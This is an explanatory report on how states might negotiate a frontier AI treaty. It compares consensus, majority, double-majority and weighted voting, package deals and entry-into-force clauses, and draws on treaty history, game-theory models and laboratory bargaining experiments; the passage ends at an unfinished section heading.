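# Decision rules for negotiating a frontier AI treaty: consensus, majority votes, package deals and drafting conventions

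## How states decide on a treaty, and how to judge the result

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. When many states negotiate one, they need a decision rule, which sets how much agreement the group needs to act. The rule might require two thirds of the votes, a yes from every state, or only that no state objects. It shapes the text before anyone votes, because negotiators write it to win over the states whose agreement they need. Delegations therefore often argue about the rule before the substance, and some negotiations never reach the substance.

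Researchers, campaigners and some politicians want a treaty that would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments have discussed AI at summits and at the UN but have not agreed on such limits. Whoever drafts a treaty will have to choose a negotiating procedure, and the long record of negotiations on weapons, pollution, trade and the oceans shows what different procedures tend to produce.

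### From mandate to amendment

Negotiations usually begin with a mandate, which is a resolution of the UN General Assembly or another standing body that calls for talks and sometimes sets a deadline. At the UN, states then normally appoint a chair or two co-chairs, the chair circulates a timetable, and delegations work through successive drafts, starting from a "zero draft" (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026, *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*).

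The mandate for a negotiation can set its decision rule. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, gives one example where it did and one where it did not. The General Assembly told its 2021–2025 working group on cybersecurity to act by consensus. It set no rule for negotiating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so the Assembly's own rules applied, which allow voting. A consensus requirement at this early stage can stop talks from starting. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates arms treaties, works by consensus and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years because its members cannot agree on what to negotiate. Ebo and Prizeman add that states that share an objector's view can stay silent and let it object, so outsiders cannot tell how isolated the objector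 is.

A conference then needs rules of procedure. If the states cannot agree on a voting rule, Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that codifies how treaties work, supplies a default. An international conference adopts a text by the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. (Outside a conference, all the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption.) Formally, then, states that want consensus at a conference must first win a two-thirds vote for it. But states often follow consensus out of habit, as they usually do in disarmament talks even where the rules permit a vote.

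Adopting a treaty settles its final wording but does not bind any state. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It becomes bound through its own later consent, which a majority of other states cannot give for it. That consent usually takes the form of ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament.

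A state that has ratified a treaty owes little under it until the treaty enters into force. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, shows how much the conditions for entry into force vary. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two ratifications, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Some treaties also set conditions on which states must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, required 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Drafters use such conditions to ensure that the states crucial to a treaty's operation are parties from the start, but the handbook notes that these conditions normally delay entry into force.

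Amendments can follow yet another rule. By default, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, which can leave two versions of a treaty in force at once. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child decided to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment did not gather enough acceptances until November 2002. Applied literally, the default rule would have created a committee of eighteen for some states and ten for the rest, but the parties sensibly did not apply it that way.

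The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was subject to several of these rules in turn. States tried to agree on it by consensus in the Conference on Disarmament but failed. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India voting against. But the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. India is one of them and has not ratified, so the treaty is still not in force despite the Assembly's vote. If it ever enters into force, amending it will take a majority of all parties with no party voting against.

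The UN Charter has similar rules for its own revision. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can convene a review conference, though the UN has never held one. Two thirds of the conference can recommend a change, which takes effect only when two thirds of UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council. Any permanent member can therefore block a change by not ratifying it, but cannot alone prevent the conference from meeting or making its recommendation.

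### The decision rules

*Consensus* means that no participant formally objects. No state has to vote in favour, and a state can let a text pass while recording doubts about much of it. A single objection is enough to prevent consensus. When Iran, North Korea and Syria opposed the draft Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, some delegations suggested that the overwhelming support for it might still count as consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not.

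*Unanimity* is stricter than consensus because every participant must say yes, while under consensus a state can stay silent without blocking the decision. Amendments to the European Union's founding treaties, for example, take effect only after every member state has ratified them. Unanimity is also possible without consensus. At a 2018 conference on small arms, states approved the final document by 98 votes to none, but Ebo and Prizeman do not count it as consensus in the strict sense, because objections to two paragraphs on ammunition had forced separate votes.

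A *supermajority* is any required share above one half, most often the two thirds of Article 9. The usual definition of "present and voting" covers only states that vote yes or no, so abstentions are not counted. If 150 states attend and 60 abstain, 60 yes votes from the remaining 90 are enough to adopt the text. Many conferences combine a supermajority with consensus. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, must exhaust all efforts at consensus and wait 48 hours before they may vote, and they have never adopted a decision by vote.

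A *double majority* requires two majorities at once. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), parties that fail to reach consensus on tightening its controls can decide by a two-thirds vote, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries that enjoy special terms and a majority of the other parties. The original text instead required two thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the heavy users. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that rule, giving developing countries a collective veto, and set up a fund to pay their costs of complying.

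*Weighted voting* gives some states more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial distress, a member's votes depend mostly on a formula for the size of its economy, and changes to the founding agreement need 85 percent of the total vote. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by a research group, notes that only the United States can block such a change alone.

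The other two procedures are ways to put an agreement together, and either can be used with any of the thresholds above. In a *package deal*, states negotiate many issues together and accept or refuse the whole. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covered navigation, fishing and seabed mining in a single text, so a state that cared about one issue could make concessions on another. A *drafting convention* is an assembly that meets for a limited time to write a founding text, which others then ratify. The standard example is the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, whose delegates wrote the United States Constitution in one summer and sent it to specially elected conventions in the states. Many treaties are also called conventions, which can cause confusion. A *framework convention*, for example, is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves the firm duties to later protocols,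 as the 1985 ozone convention did for the Montreal Protocol.

### A vote cannot conscript the outvoted

Whichever procedure states use, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. A treaty rule can come to bind other states if it becomes general customary law, but this is slow and uncertain. A conference majority can therefore adopt a text over a state's objection, but it cannot bind that state to it. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, with one against and one abstention. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations, and none is bound by the treaty.

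Voting is still useful because it stops an objector from blocking the text for everyone else, so the states that want the agreement can go ahead among themselves. How useful this is depends on whether the agreement can work without the objector, which varies a great deal by subject.

States can also agree in advance to be bound by votes they may later lose. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is the clearest case. Decisions under it bind all parties, including any that voted no, and normally take effect six months after the official notice goes out. The parties used this procedure in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. For one group of ozone-destroying chemicals, the London text set 2000 as the end date for consumption, and the parties brought it forward to 1996 at Copenhagen for every state that had accepted controls on that group. This advance consent covers tighter limits on chemicals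 already under control, but adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment that states must ratify. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, a country's emissions target can change only with its written consent.

### Four yardsticks

Which procedure does best depends on what one measures, and four measures recur in the chapters that follow.

*Speed* should be measured over three periods. The time from mandate to adoption shows how quickly negotiators agree. The time from adoption to entry into force matters as much, because a treaty can be adopted and still not be in force decades later, as with the test ban. The time an amendment needs to take effect matters as much too. It is six months under the ozone rule, but was about seven years for the enlargement of the children's rights committee.

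*Depth*, the measure of ambition used here, is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. It is the hardest of the four to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Analysts compare a treaty's targets with forecasts made beforehand, or use rougher signs such as numerical limits and inspections. The Montreal Protocol does well by these signs because it measures consumption against a 1986 baseline and, for several groups of chemicals, cuts it to zero. But a pledge to cut something that was declining anyway could look just as strict and have no depth.

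*Holdout behaviour* means withholding agreement to a deal, because a state either dislikes it or hopes to gain something in return for accepting it. The two motives look alike from outside, and theorists have built models to separate them. Observers can record who objected, what concessions they obtained, and whether they joined afterwards. Industrialised states' resistance to the seabed-mining part of the law of the sea convention, for example, led to a separate agreement in 1994 that addressed their concerns. Official records of consensus are a poor guide to whether every state agrees. When a UN working group finished a set of voluntary guidelines on ammunition in 2023, Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from it without blocking it, and Russia later stated that it did not intend to follow them. After long haggling, the group recorded in its report that it had adopted the text "without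 a vote", which avoided the word "consensus".

*Later compliance* means whether parties do what they promised. The evidence comes mainly from reporting. Parties to the Montreal Protocol submit yearly figures on production and trade, and under Kyoto, expert teams reviewed each country's submission. Some caution is needed because governments supply most of the numbers themselves. A bigger problem is that a high compliance rate may only mean that the treaty asked for little, or that the states likely to break it never joined. Compliance figures are therefore of little use unless one also knows the treaty's depth and membership.

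### What is particular to frontier AI

A critical state is one whose absence would defeat a treaty's purpose. For frontier AI, the few critical states are above all the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and then the places that control essential steps in making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. In a vote of all 193 UN members, 129 are enough for two thirds, so a text could pass with every critical state opposed. (Taiwan has no seat at the UN and would not vote.) Ebo and Prizeman think that flexible voting could work for humanitarian norms with broad support, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states concerned. Limits on frontier AI look much more like measures on nuclear weapons. Naming the critical states in the entry-into-force clause would ensure that the treaty took effect only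 with all of them, but it would also let any one of them block it, as India can block the test ban.

The technology also changes faster than treaties usually do, so a limit defined by today's computing power or capabilities could be obsolete before an ordinary amendment took effect. A single non-member could also do disproportionate harm. If one country stays out of a tobacco treaty, other countries keep most of the health benefits. But if an advanced AI system can cause damage across borders, as supporters of a treaty fear, one developer in one non-member state might be enough to cause it, and other developers could move there. How likely this is remains in dispute, but the more seriously governments take the risk, the more a holdout can ask for in return for joining. The ozone treaty's parties dealt with a milder version of this problem by banning trade in the controlled chemicals with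 non-parties, except those that could show they complied in practice. Advanced chips might provide similar leverage over AI, but the states that would have to withhold them are themselves critical states and would first have to agree.

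## What theory predicts about holdouts, depth and compliance

Formal models reduce a negotiation to a few quantities, such as what each state gains from a deal and how much it cares about the future. They show what follows from certain assumptions, and a reader can then ask whether those assumptions fit, but they cannot forecast a particular conference. Much of this work builds on a trade-off that two American economists described in 1962.

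### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a group's voting rule without knowing what the group will later vote on. Any rule exposes that person to two kinds of cost. *External costs* are the losses from decisions that others pass over the person's objection. They shrink as the required share of votes grows, and vanish under unanimity. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They grow with the required share, and rise steeply near unanimity, when each remaining member knows that the group cannot act without it. Buchanan and Tullock concede that if only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship (chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*). The rule with the lowest total cost is the one at which requiring one more member's consent would add as much in decision costs as it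 saved in external costs (chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*).

Suppose that k members of a group of ten must agree, that decision costs are k², and that external costs are (10 − k)². The total is lowest, at 50, when k is 5. If losing a vote does four times as much harm, the best k rises to 8, and if it does nine times as much, to 9. The formulas are arbitrary, but in general, the more a bad decision could harm the members, the closer their voting rule should be to unanimity.

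Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states, and call the cost of losing a vote an "exploitation cost". According to Forethought's summary, they expect states with similar interests to accept lower thresholds, since a majority of similar states is unlikely to choose something that badly hurts the rest. They expect the same of patient states, which tend to be rich. They find all existing voting systems unsatisfactory, and blame this more on the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and protective than on the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of buying votes is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A state that cares a great deal can then pay to outvote several that hardly care. Posner and Sykes admit that governments may not adopt anything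 so unusual soon.

The trade-off assumes that a decision binds the states that lose the vote. A treaty conference's vote to adopt a text does not bind them, so the external cost of losing should be fairly small. States should therefore accept low thresholds for adopting a text and insist on high ones where votes bind, as they do under the ozone treaty. Many governments want consensus even for adoption, which suggests that they expect an adopted text to hurt them even if it doesn't bind them, perhaps through pressure to join. A right to leave also reduces the harm from losing a vote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states treat such a right as insurance when they join organisations that decide by majority.

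### One refusal among 190 states

Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity partly because the chance of agreement shrinks with each additional state whose acceptance is required. If each of 190 states independently accepts a text with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99^190, or about 15 percent. With a probability of 0.95, it is about 1 in 17,000. A two-thirds rule needs only 127 states to accept, and it would succeed more than 99 percent of the time even if each state's probability were 0.75.

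In practice, states coordinate in regional groups, follow allies and watch their rivals, so their decisions are not independent. If the 190 states formed ten blocs, each deciding as one, the chance of full acceptance would be about 90 percent. Negotiators also rewrite the text to win over reluctant states, so the probabilities of acceptance change during the talks.

But the consensus rule can also make refusal more likely. Because a single objection blocks agreement, a state that finds the text acceptable may still refuse in the hope of winning a concession. The calculation treats refusal as a matter of chance, so it doesn't account for this kind of strategic holdout.

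### The least ambitious state

Negotiators usually get past a refusal by weakening the text. The political scientist Arild Underdal called the result the "law of the least ambitious program". Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, summarize it as the claim that the least enthusiastic party tends to set the limit on what states do together.

In a simple example, five states would accept limits of strictness up to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a treaty's effect is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of the regulated activity in its member states. Consensus produces a text at 2, which all five join, for an effect of 2 × 100 = 200. A simple majority could adopt a text at 6, and the first two states would then stay out. If those two hold 70 percent of the activity, the effect is 6 × 30 = 180, slightly worse than consensus. If they hold 20 percent, it is 6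 × 80 = 480. The majority text does better whenever the states that join it hold more than a third of the activity.

A two-thirds rule, the default at treaty conferences, requires four of the five states, so it produces a text at 4. The table adds this case and assumes the first two states split their share evenly.

| Strictness of the text | States that must agree | Effect if the first two hold 35% each | Effect if the first two hold 10% each |
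|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 × 100 = 200 | 2 × 100 = 200 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 4 × 65 = 260 | 4 × 90 = 360 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 6 × 30 = 180 | 6 × 80 = 480 |

When two large states are reluctant, going ahead without one of them is worthwhile, but going ahead without both is not. A rule that counts states cannot capture this difference because it does not account for where the activity takes place.

This calculation leaves out several factors. If the text at 6 drives a quarter of its members' activity to the two non-members, coverage falls from 80 percent to 60 and the effect from 480 to 360, and the non-members have even less reason to join. Side payments can help bring them in. Where the first two states hold 70 percent of the activity, bringing both into a text at 6 would raise the effect from 180 to 600, so the other three could afford to pay them quite a lot. Threats, such as trade restrictions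 on non-members, might work more cheaply if the non-members believe them. A state's maximum can also depend on what other states accept, since a government may accept 6 only if its main competitor does too.

Multiplying strictness by coverage may also be the wrong measure. It suits pollutants that mix in the atmosphere, where avoiding a tonne has the same benefit in any country. Supporters of an AI treaty fear a danger that a single non-member could cause, and the right measure for that is the lowest strictness that applies anywhere. On that measure, consensus scores 2, and the two more ambitious texts score 0 while anyone with the relevant capability stays outside.

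Hovi and Sprinz point out that Underdal's law concerns unanimity, while many international bodies vote by majority. The law also assumes that each state goes back to deciding for itself if talks fail, but often an existing agreement continues. Suppose the five states already had a treaty at 5 that they could change only by unanimity. The least ambitious state could block a stricter version, but the others could block a weaker one, so the least ambitious state could return to 2 only by leaving.

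The example also applies the same limit to every state. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues cite a model by Gilligan in which deep commitments conflict with wide membership only if all members must adopt the same level of policy. In the case where the first two states hold 35 percent each and the other three hold 10 percent each, the treaty would score 450 if each state accepted its own maximum, and all five would be members. But every government would then have a reason to understate its maximum, and activity could shift to the members with the loosest limits.

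### When outvoted states go along

Some decisions work only if every state carries them out, including those that voted no, but no court or police force can make a sovereign state comply. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask when majority decisions can hold without outside enforcement.

In their model, countries face a long series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to change a common tariff. Every country gets the same benefit, but only if all of them act. The cost of acting varies, and a country learns its own cost only when the issue comes up. An outvoted country weighs what it would save by defecting now against the future cooperation it would lose.

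In a two-country example from Maggi and Morelli's 2003 working paper, acting gives each country a benefit of 1 at a cost of either 0.5 or 1.2. When the countries disagree, acting brings the willing one 0.5 and costs the reluctant one 0.2, a joint gain of 0.3. Before they know their costs, both would therefore prefer a rule under which they act whenever either is willing. To see whether they would comply with that rule, assume also that each cost is equally likely and that the two countries' costs are independent. The rule then gives each country an average of 0.2 per period, against 0.125 under unanimity. By defecting, a reluctant country saves 0.2 once and gives up an average of 0.2 in every later period. It complies if it values the next period's payoff at least half as much as today's.

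The same pattern holds with more countries. Above a critical level of patience, the best rule is the majority rule that would be best with perfect enforcement, and below it the best rule is unanimity. No threshold in between is ever best. Raising the required majority from 60 to 80 percent does not reduce an outvoted country's temptation to defect, which disappears only when no country can lose a vote. By contrast, Buchanan and Tullock's curves are smooth, so a slightly higher threshold gives slightly more protection. Patience in the model also represents stable governments and frequent decisions, because members of an organisation that decides often have more to lose.

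Maggi and Morelli also conclude that an organisation whose members are moderately patient should use majority votes for technical matters and unanimity for sensitive ones, roughly as the European Union does. They predict that members who usually agree can sustain majority voting more easily, because they expect to gain more from future cooperation. Compensating outvoted members also helps in their model, but only up to a point, because the states that owe the money may not pay it and supporters of a measure may vote against it to collect the payment.

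The model makes the strong assumption that countries start out identical and cannot foresee which side of future issues they will be on. This is plausible for a standing organisation with a long agenda, but much less so for a frontier AI treaty, because the United States and China already know that the limits would fall largely on their own developers. The model also assumes that members punish defection by permanently ending cooperation, a punishment they would want to call off as soon as they had to carry it out. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the defector instead.

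They also expect, but do not prove, that where some countries have less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule may give only those countries a veto. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) gives a practical reason for favouring powerful states in a similar way: large states with too few votes may participate less, or work behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. A later model in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) drops the assumption of identical preferences. In this model, which leaves out side payments, constant voting weights that can differ between countries are efficient if the countries are very patient.

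### High compliance may mean an easy treaty

States comply with most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that most lapses come from vague texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom object that states avoid writing treaties they expect to break. Their analogy is a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces.

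In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its tariffs again for some time. Deeper cuts benefit both countries, but the immediate gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit. A cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. If each country values the next period's payoff at 95 percent of today's, even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The two countries would have reason to cheat on a deeper cut whatever procedure a conference used to adopt it.

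Compliance rates alone would therefore make consensus look better than it is. Suppose every party to a text of strictness 2 complies fully, while the parties to a text of strictness 6 do on average 70 percent of what they promised. The second treaty has the lower compliance rate, but its parties do, on average, more than twice as much.

Downs and colleagues find the expected pattern in arms control. SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985, close to what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly; one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size. Downs and colleagues also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified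 it, although its numerical limits suggest a deeper agreement.

They admit that some deep agreements have few enforcement provisions. Treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts in missiles and in conventional forces in Europe, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened without them. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement has, but they object that governments know much less about how to bring about such changes.

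One possible remedy is to admit only states that will seldom need to defect, which might explain why many deep agreements have few members. Negotiators can also choose duties whose violations are easier to detect and punish. Before 1978, oil discharges from tankers ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

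### Why lasting deals invite harder bargaining

Patience makes agreements easier to enforce, both in the tariff model and in Maggi and Morelli's. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that patience can also make them slower to reach. In Fearon's model, two states must first choose between two deals, each favouring a different state, and then enforce the one they chose. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each holds out for the deal that favours it until one gives in. Meanwhile, both go without the benefits of an agreement.

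If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the values of the better and the worse deal to the first state, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Fearon's example sets x at 1, y at 0, both costs at 5 and r at 10 percent. The expected delay is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If r falls to 5 percent, the expected delay doubles to two years, and at 1 percent it is ten. A patient state gains more from holding out, because it will enjoy the better deal for longer, and it minds the wait less. Cheap delay has a similar effect. With r at 10 percent and both costs at 1 instead of 5, the expected delay is five years. A government that thinks it is winning a race in AI may see little cost in having no treaty,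 and could hold out for a long time.

States settle sooner if the gains from a deal will last only for a fixed period. This supports short terms and review dates, though a review may only postpone the dispute.

Fearon also warns against generalizing from the negotiations that take place, because states bargain seriously only if they think they can enforce the result. Otherwise they tend to sign something vague, perhaps a framework agreement, or do not negotiate at all. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore see much haggling and little fear of cheating, even if fear of cheating prevented many other talks from starting.

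The model's weakest assumption, as Fearon says, is that only two deals are possible. Negotiators can usually split the difference, and in some models with many possible deals they agree immediately. In others, states that do not know each other's limits still hold out to show that they need better terms. The model also has only two states, so it cannot represent a vote. In a larger group, a majority could proceed without a holdout, but that helps little if the holdout is a critical state.

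### Waiting for enough members

The economist Scott Barrett has analysed how minimum-participation clauses, which set the ratification threshold for a treaty to enter into force, change states' incentives. Their main attraction is that no state has to take on the treaty's obligations while most others stay out.

In a simple example, each of ten identical states can accept a limit that imposes a burden of 4 on it and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone loses 3, but if all ten act, each gains 6. If the treaty requires five members and exactly five join, each member gains 1, and none wants to leave because its departure would end the treaty. But no sixth state joins, because it already gains 5 as an outsider and would gain only 2 as a member. A clause that requires all ten seems to solve this, since each state must then choose between gaining 6 and gaining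 nothing.

However, the other states may not stick to the clause. If nine ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine can each still gain 5 by changing the clause and going ahead. The tenth can foresee this, stay out and collect 9. It would want a payment of at least 3 to join, and the others would pay up to 9 between them, because its membership is worth 1 to each. If the tenth is a critical state without which the treaty achieves nothing, the other nine have no fallback and could pay up to 54 between them for its ratification.

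These calculations assume that the states are alike and know one another's costs and benefits. When states are unequal, the number of ratifications is a poor guide to how much of the problem the treaty covers, unless the entry-into-force clause adds a condition like Kyoto's on emissions. The free-riding also depends on outsiders getting the benefits. In one version of Maggi and Morelli's model, the willing states act once there are enough of them, and outsiders get nothing. That version fits a currency union much better than protection from a danger that crosses borders.

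### Linking issues

Negotiators can also try to win over a holdout by giving it something on another issue. Suppose state A would gain 5 and state B would lose 2 on one issue, and the reverse on a second. If both states must agree to each issue separately, both proposals fail. If they adopt the two together, each state gains 3. The package works like a side payment, which is useful where governments could not openly pay each other in cash.

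The same link can also make every issue fail. If B discovers that the first issue would cost it 7 instead of 2, the package leaves B 2 worse off, so B refuses it and the second issue fails as well. Adding a third issue on which each state would gain 1 does not help. That issue would pass on its own, but the package would still leave B 1 worse off, so all three fail. Dropping the first issue does not save the other two, because A would then lose overall. The states can pass the third issue only by deciding it separately.

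If the chance of settling each issue is independent of the others, adding issues to a package lowers the chance of full agreement, just as adding parties does. Negotiators with a 95 percent chance of settling each of ten issues have only about a 60 percent chance of settling all ten. The independence assumption is again unrealistic, because negotiators link issues so that a concession on one can make another easier to settle.

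The two-state example also assumes that both governments know what each issue is worth to the other and keep their promises. But a state may exaggerate its losses on one issue to get more on another, or collect its gains first and then fail to deliver its half of the bargain. Linking issues can help with the second problem, because the other side can retaliate by withdrawing cooperation elsewhere. Downs and colleagues give US–Soviet relations in Henry Kissinger's time as an example. However, such retaliation also means that a quarrel over one issue can end cooperation on others where both sides were keeping their word.

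## Laboratory experiments on voting rules and shared commitments

States usually choose their own decision rules, so it is hard to tell whether a rule caused an outcome or states picked the rule because they expected that outcome. In a laboratory, the researcher assigns the rule and compares groups that differ only in how they decide. The participants are volunteers, mostly students, who negotiate over real money.

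In most bargaining experiments, a majority decision binds everyone in the group, including members who voted no. The ozone treaty's votes on tighter limits work this way, but a conference vote to adopt a treaty does not. Fewer experiments let people choose whether to take part and bind only those who do, although this design is closer to a treaty.

### Dividing a sum by majority or unanimity

The standard bargaining experiment uses a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989 as a model of legislatures. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the group tries again with a new random proposer.

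In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) used this game to test Buchanan and Tullock's claim that reaching a decision takes more time and effort under unanimity. 48 Oxford students played the game 15 times in changing groups of three, each time dividing £20 that shrank by 10 percent after each failed round. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity.

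The rule also changed who got the money. Under majority rule, proposers soon learned that they needed only one partner. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of proposals gave nothing to one member, and in those proposals the proposer typically kept almost 60 percent. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each member at least 30 percent. Unanimity therefore protected members from being left out but caused more delay, much as Buchanan and Tullock expected.

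Some of the extra delay under unanimity arises because three people must agree instead of two, but Miller and Vanberg also found that individuals bargained harder. When an offer was worth about what a member could expect from waiting, members rejected it 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. A plausible reason is that someone who turns down an offer under majority rule may get nothing in the next round.

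This second finding did not hold up well. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), 101 students bargained in groups of three or seven over £20 or £50, which halved after each failed round. Majority rule again led to faster agreement. In groups of three, 88 percent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 74 percent under unanimity; in groups of seven, the figures were 75 and 67 percent. But individuals were not generally tougher under unanimity. In groups of seven, members accepted 75 percent of offers below an equal share under unanimity and only 51 percent under majority rule. The gap in first-round passage rates between the rules did not widen in the larger groups, although Buchanan and Tullock had predicted that it would.

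Under unanimity in groups of seven, members accepted 91 percent of the proposals that others made. If the six members voting on each proposal had decided independently, about 57 percent of proposals would have passed, but 67 percent did. This is probably because members were reacting to the same text, so a greedy proposal tended to annoy several of them while a fair one pleased everyone. States also react to a common text, which is another reason to think that the earlier calculation for 190 independent states is too pessimistic, although groups of seven students are very different from 190 governments.

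### Members with more power

Unlike states, the students in these games were interchangeable. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) in which one member of each group of three could block any decision. The members with a veto got larger shares, and their groups took longer to agree.

Negotiators can also gain power from needing the deal less. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) reports an experiment in which talks could collapse after a rejection. Each member then received a fallback payment, which was higher for some than for others. Under unanimity, members with a higher fallback demanded more and others offered them more. Under majority rule, proposers more often left these members out because their votes were expensive, and they could end up earning significantly less than the rest.

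A government that thinks it is ahead in AI has a good fallback if talks fail, so consensus would strengthen its bargaining position. In the laboratory, majority rule weakened members with good fallbacks because the others could divide the money without them. It would not weaken a state in this way if the treaty could not work without that state, because the others could not leave it out.

### When the group can talk

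Talking matters a great deal in bargaining, but Miller and Vanberg's students could not speak to each other as diplomats do. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) had 155 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, divide 250 tokens in groups of five. Every division required unanimous agreement, and the tokens shrank by a fifth after each failure. Some groups could exchange public and private messages before the proposer made an offer.

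Groups that could not chat did well in their first game, but in the last five games they failed to agree in the first round 44 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for groups that could chat. The silent groups lost about 15 percent of the money to delay, and the groups with chat lost about 1 percent. In the last five games, 88 percent of first-round proposals were exact equal splits with chat, compared with 7.5 percent without it. Members mostly wrote to the whole group, and their messages were far more often about fairness than about what they wanted for themselves.

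In *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (2014), Agranov and Tergiman found that under majority rule, by contrast, talk let proposers keep a larger share, because the others competed for a place in the winning coalition.

So the delay that Miller and Vanberg found under unanimity may be due in large part to their ban on talking. But people in identical positions who are dividing cash have an obvious solution in an equal split. States with different industries and fears do not, and they can argue at length about what share of the burden is fair. Talking also carried no penalty in the 2018 experiment. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes a version where every second of discussion raised the chance that the talks would collapse, and groups under unanimity talked for longer. A conference with a fixed closing date has a similar problem.

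### When a fast agreement is a bad one

In all these games, delay is a pure loss, but in real negotiations waiting sometimes leads to a better deal. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, included this possibility in an experiment with 288 students in groups of three, all of whom could chat. Each group began with $24. If it did not agree, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Otherwise, the next round's sum was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others.

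Waiting for the larger sum was worthwhile on average in both versions, since a group that always waited could expect $32 in the first and $64 in the second. Groups waited more often under unanimity. With $48 in prospect, they put off dividing the small sum 80 percent of the time, against 54 percent under majority rule. With $96 in prospect, the figures were 95 and 73 percent. Much of the difference came from how members voted. When someone in the $48 sessions proposed dividing the small sum, members rejected the proposal 58 percent of the time under unanimity but only 7 percent under majority rule. A member who gave up a share of $24 might get no share of a larger sum later.

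In the $96 sessions, groups that decided by unanimity earned $56.25 on average and groups that decided by majority earned $47.13, according to the appendix by Agranov and colleagues. In the $48 sessions, the two kinds of groups earned about the same, partly because the unanimity groups had bad luck and more of their games ended early.

Similarly, a majority in treaty negotiations might adopt a shallow text when a deeper one was within reach. Members took the small sum because they feared being excluded from the large one, but that fear is probably weaker in treaty negotiations, since a state that loses a vote on the text can usually still join.

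### Doubting without blocking

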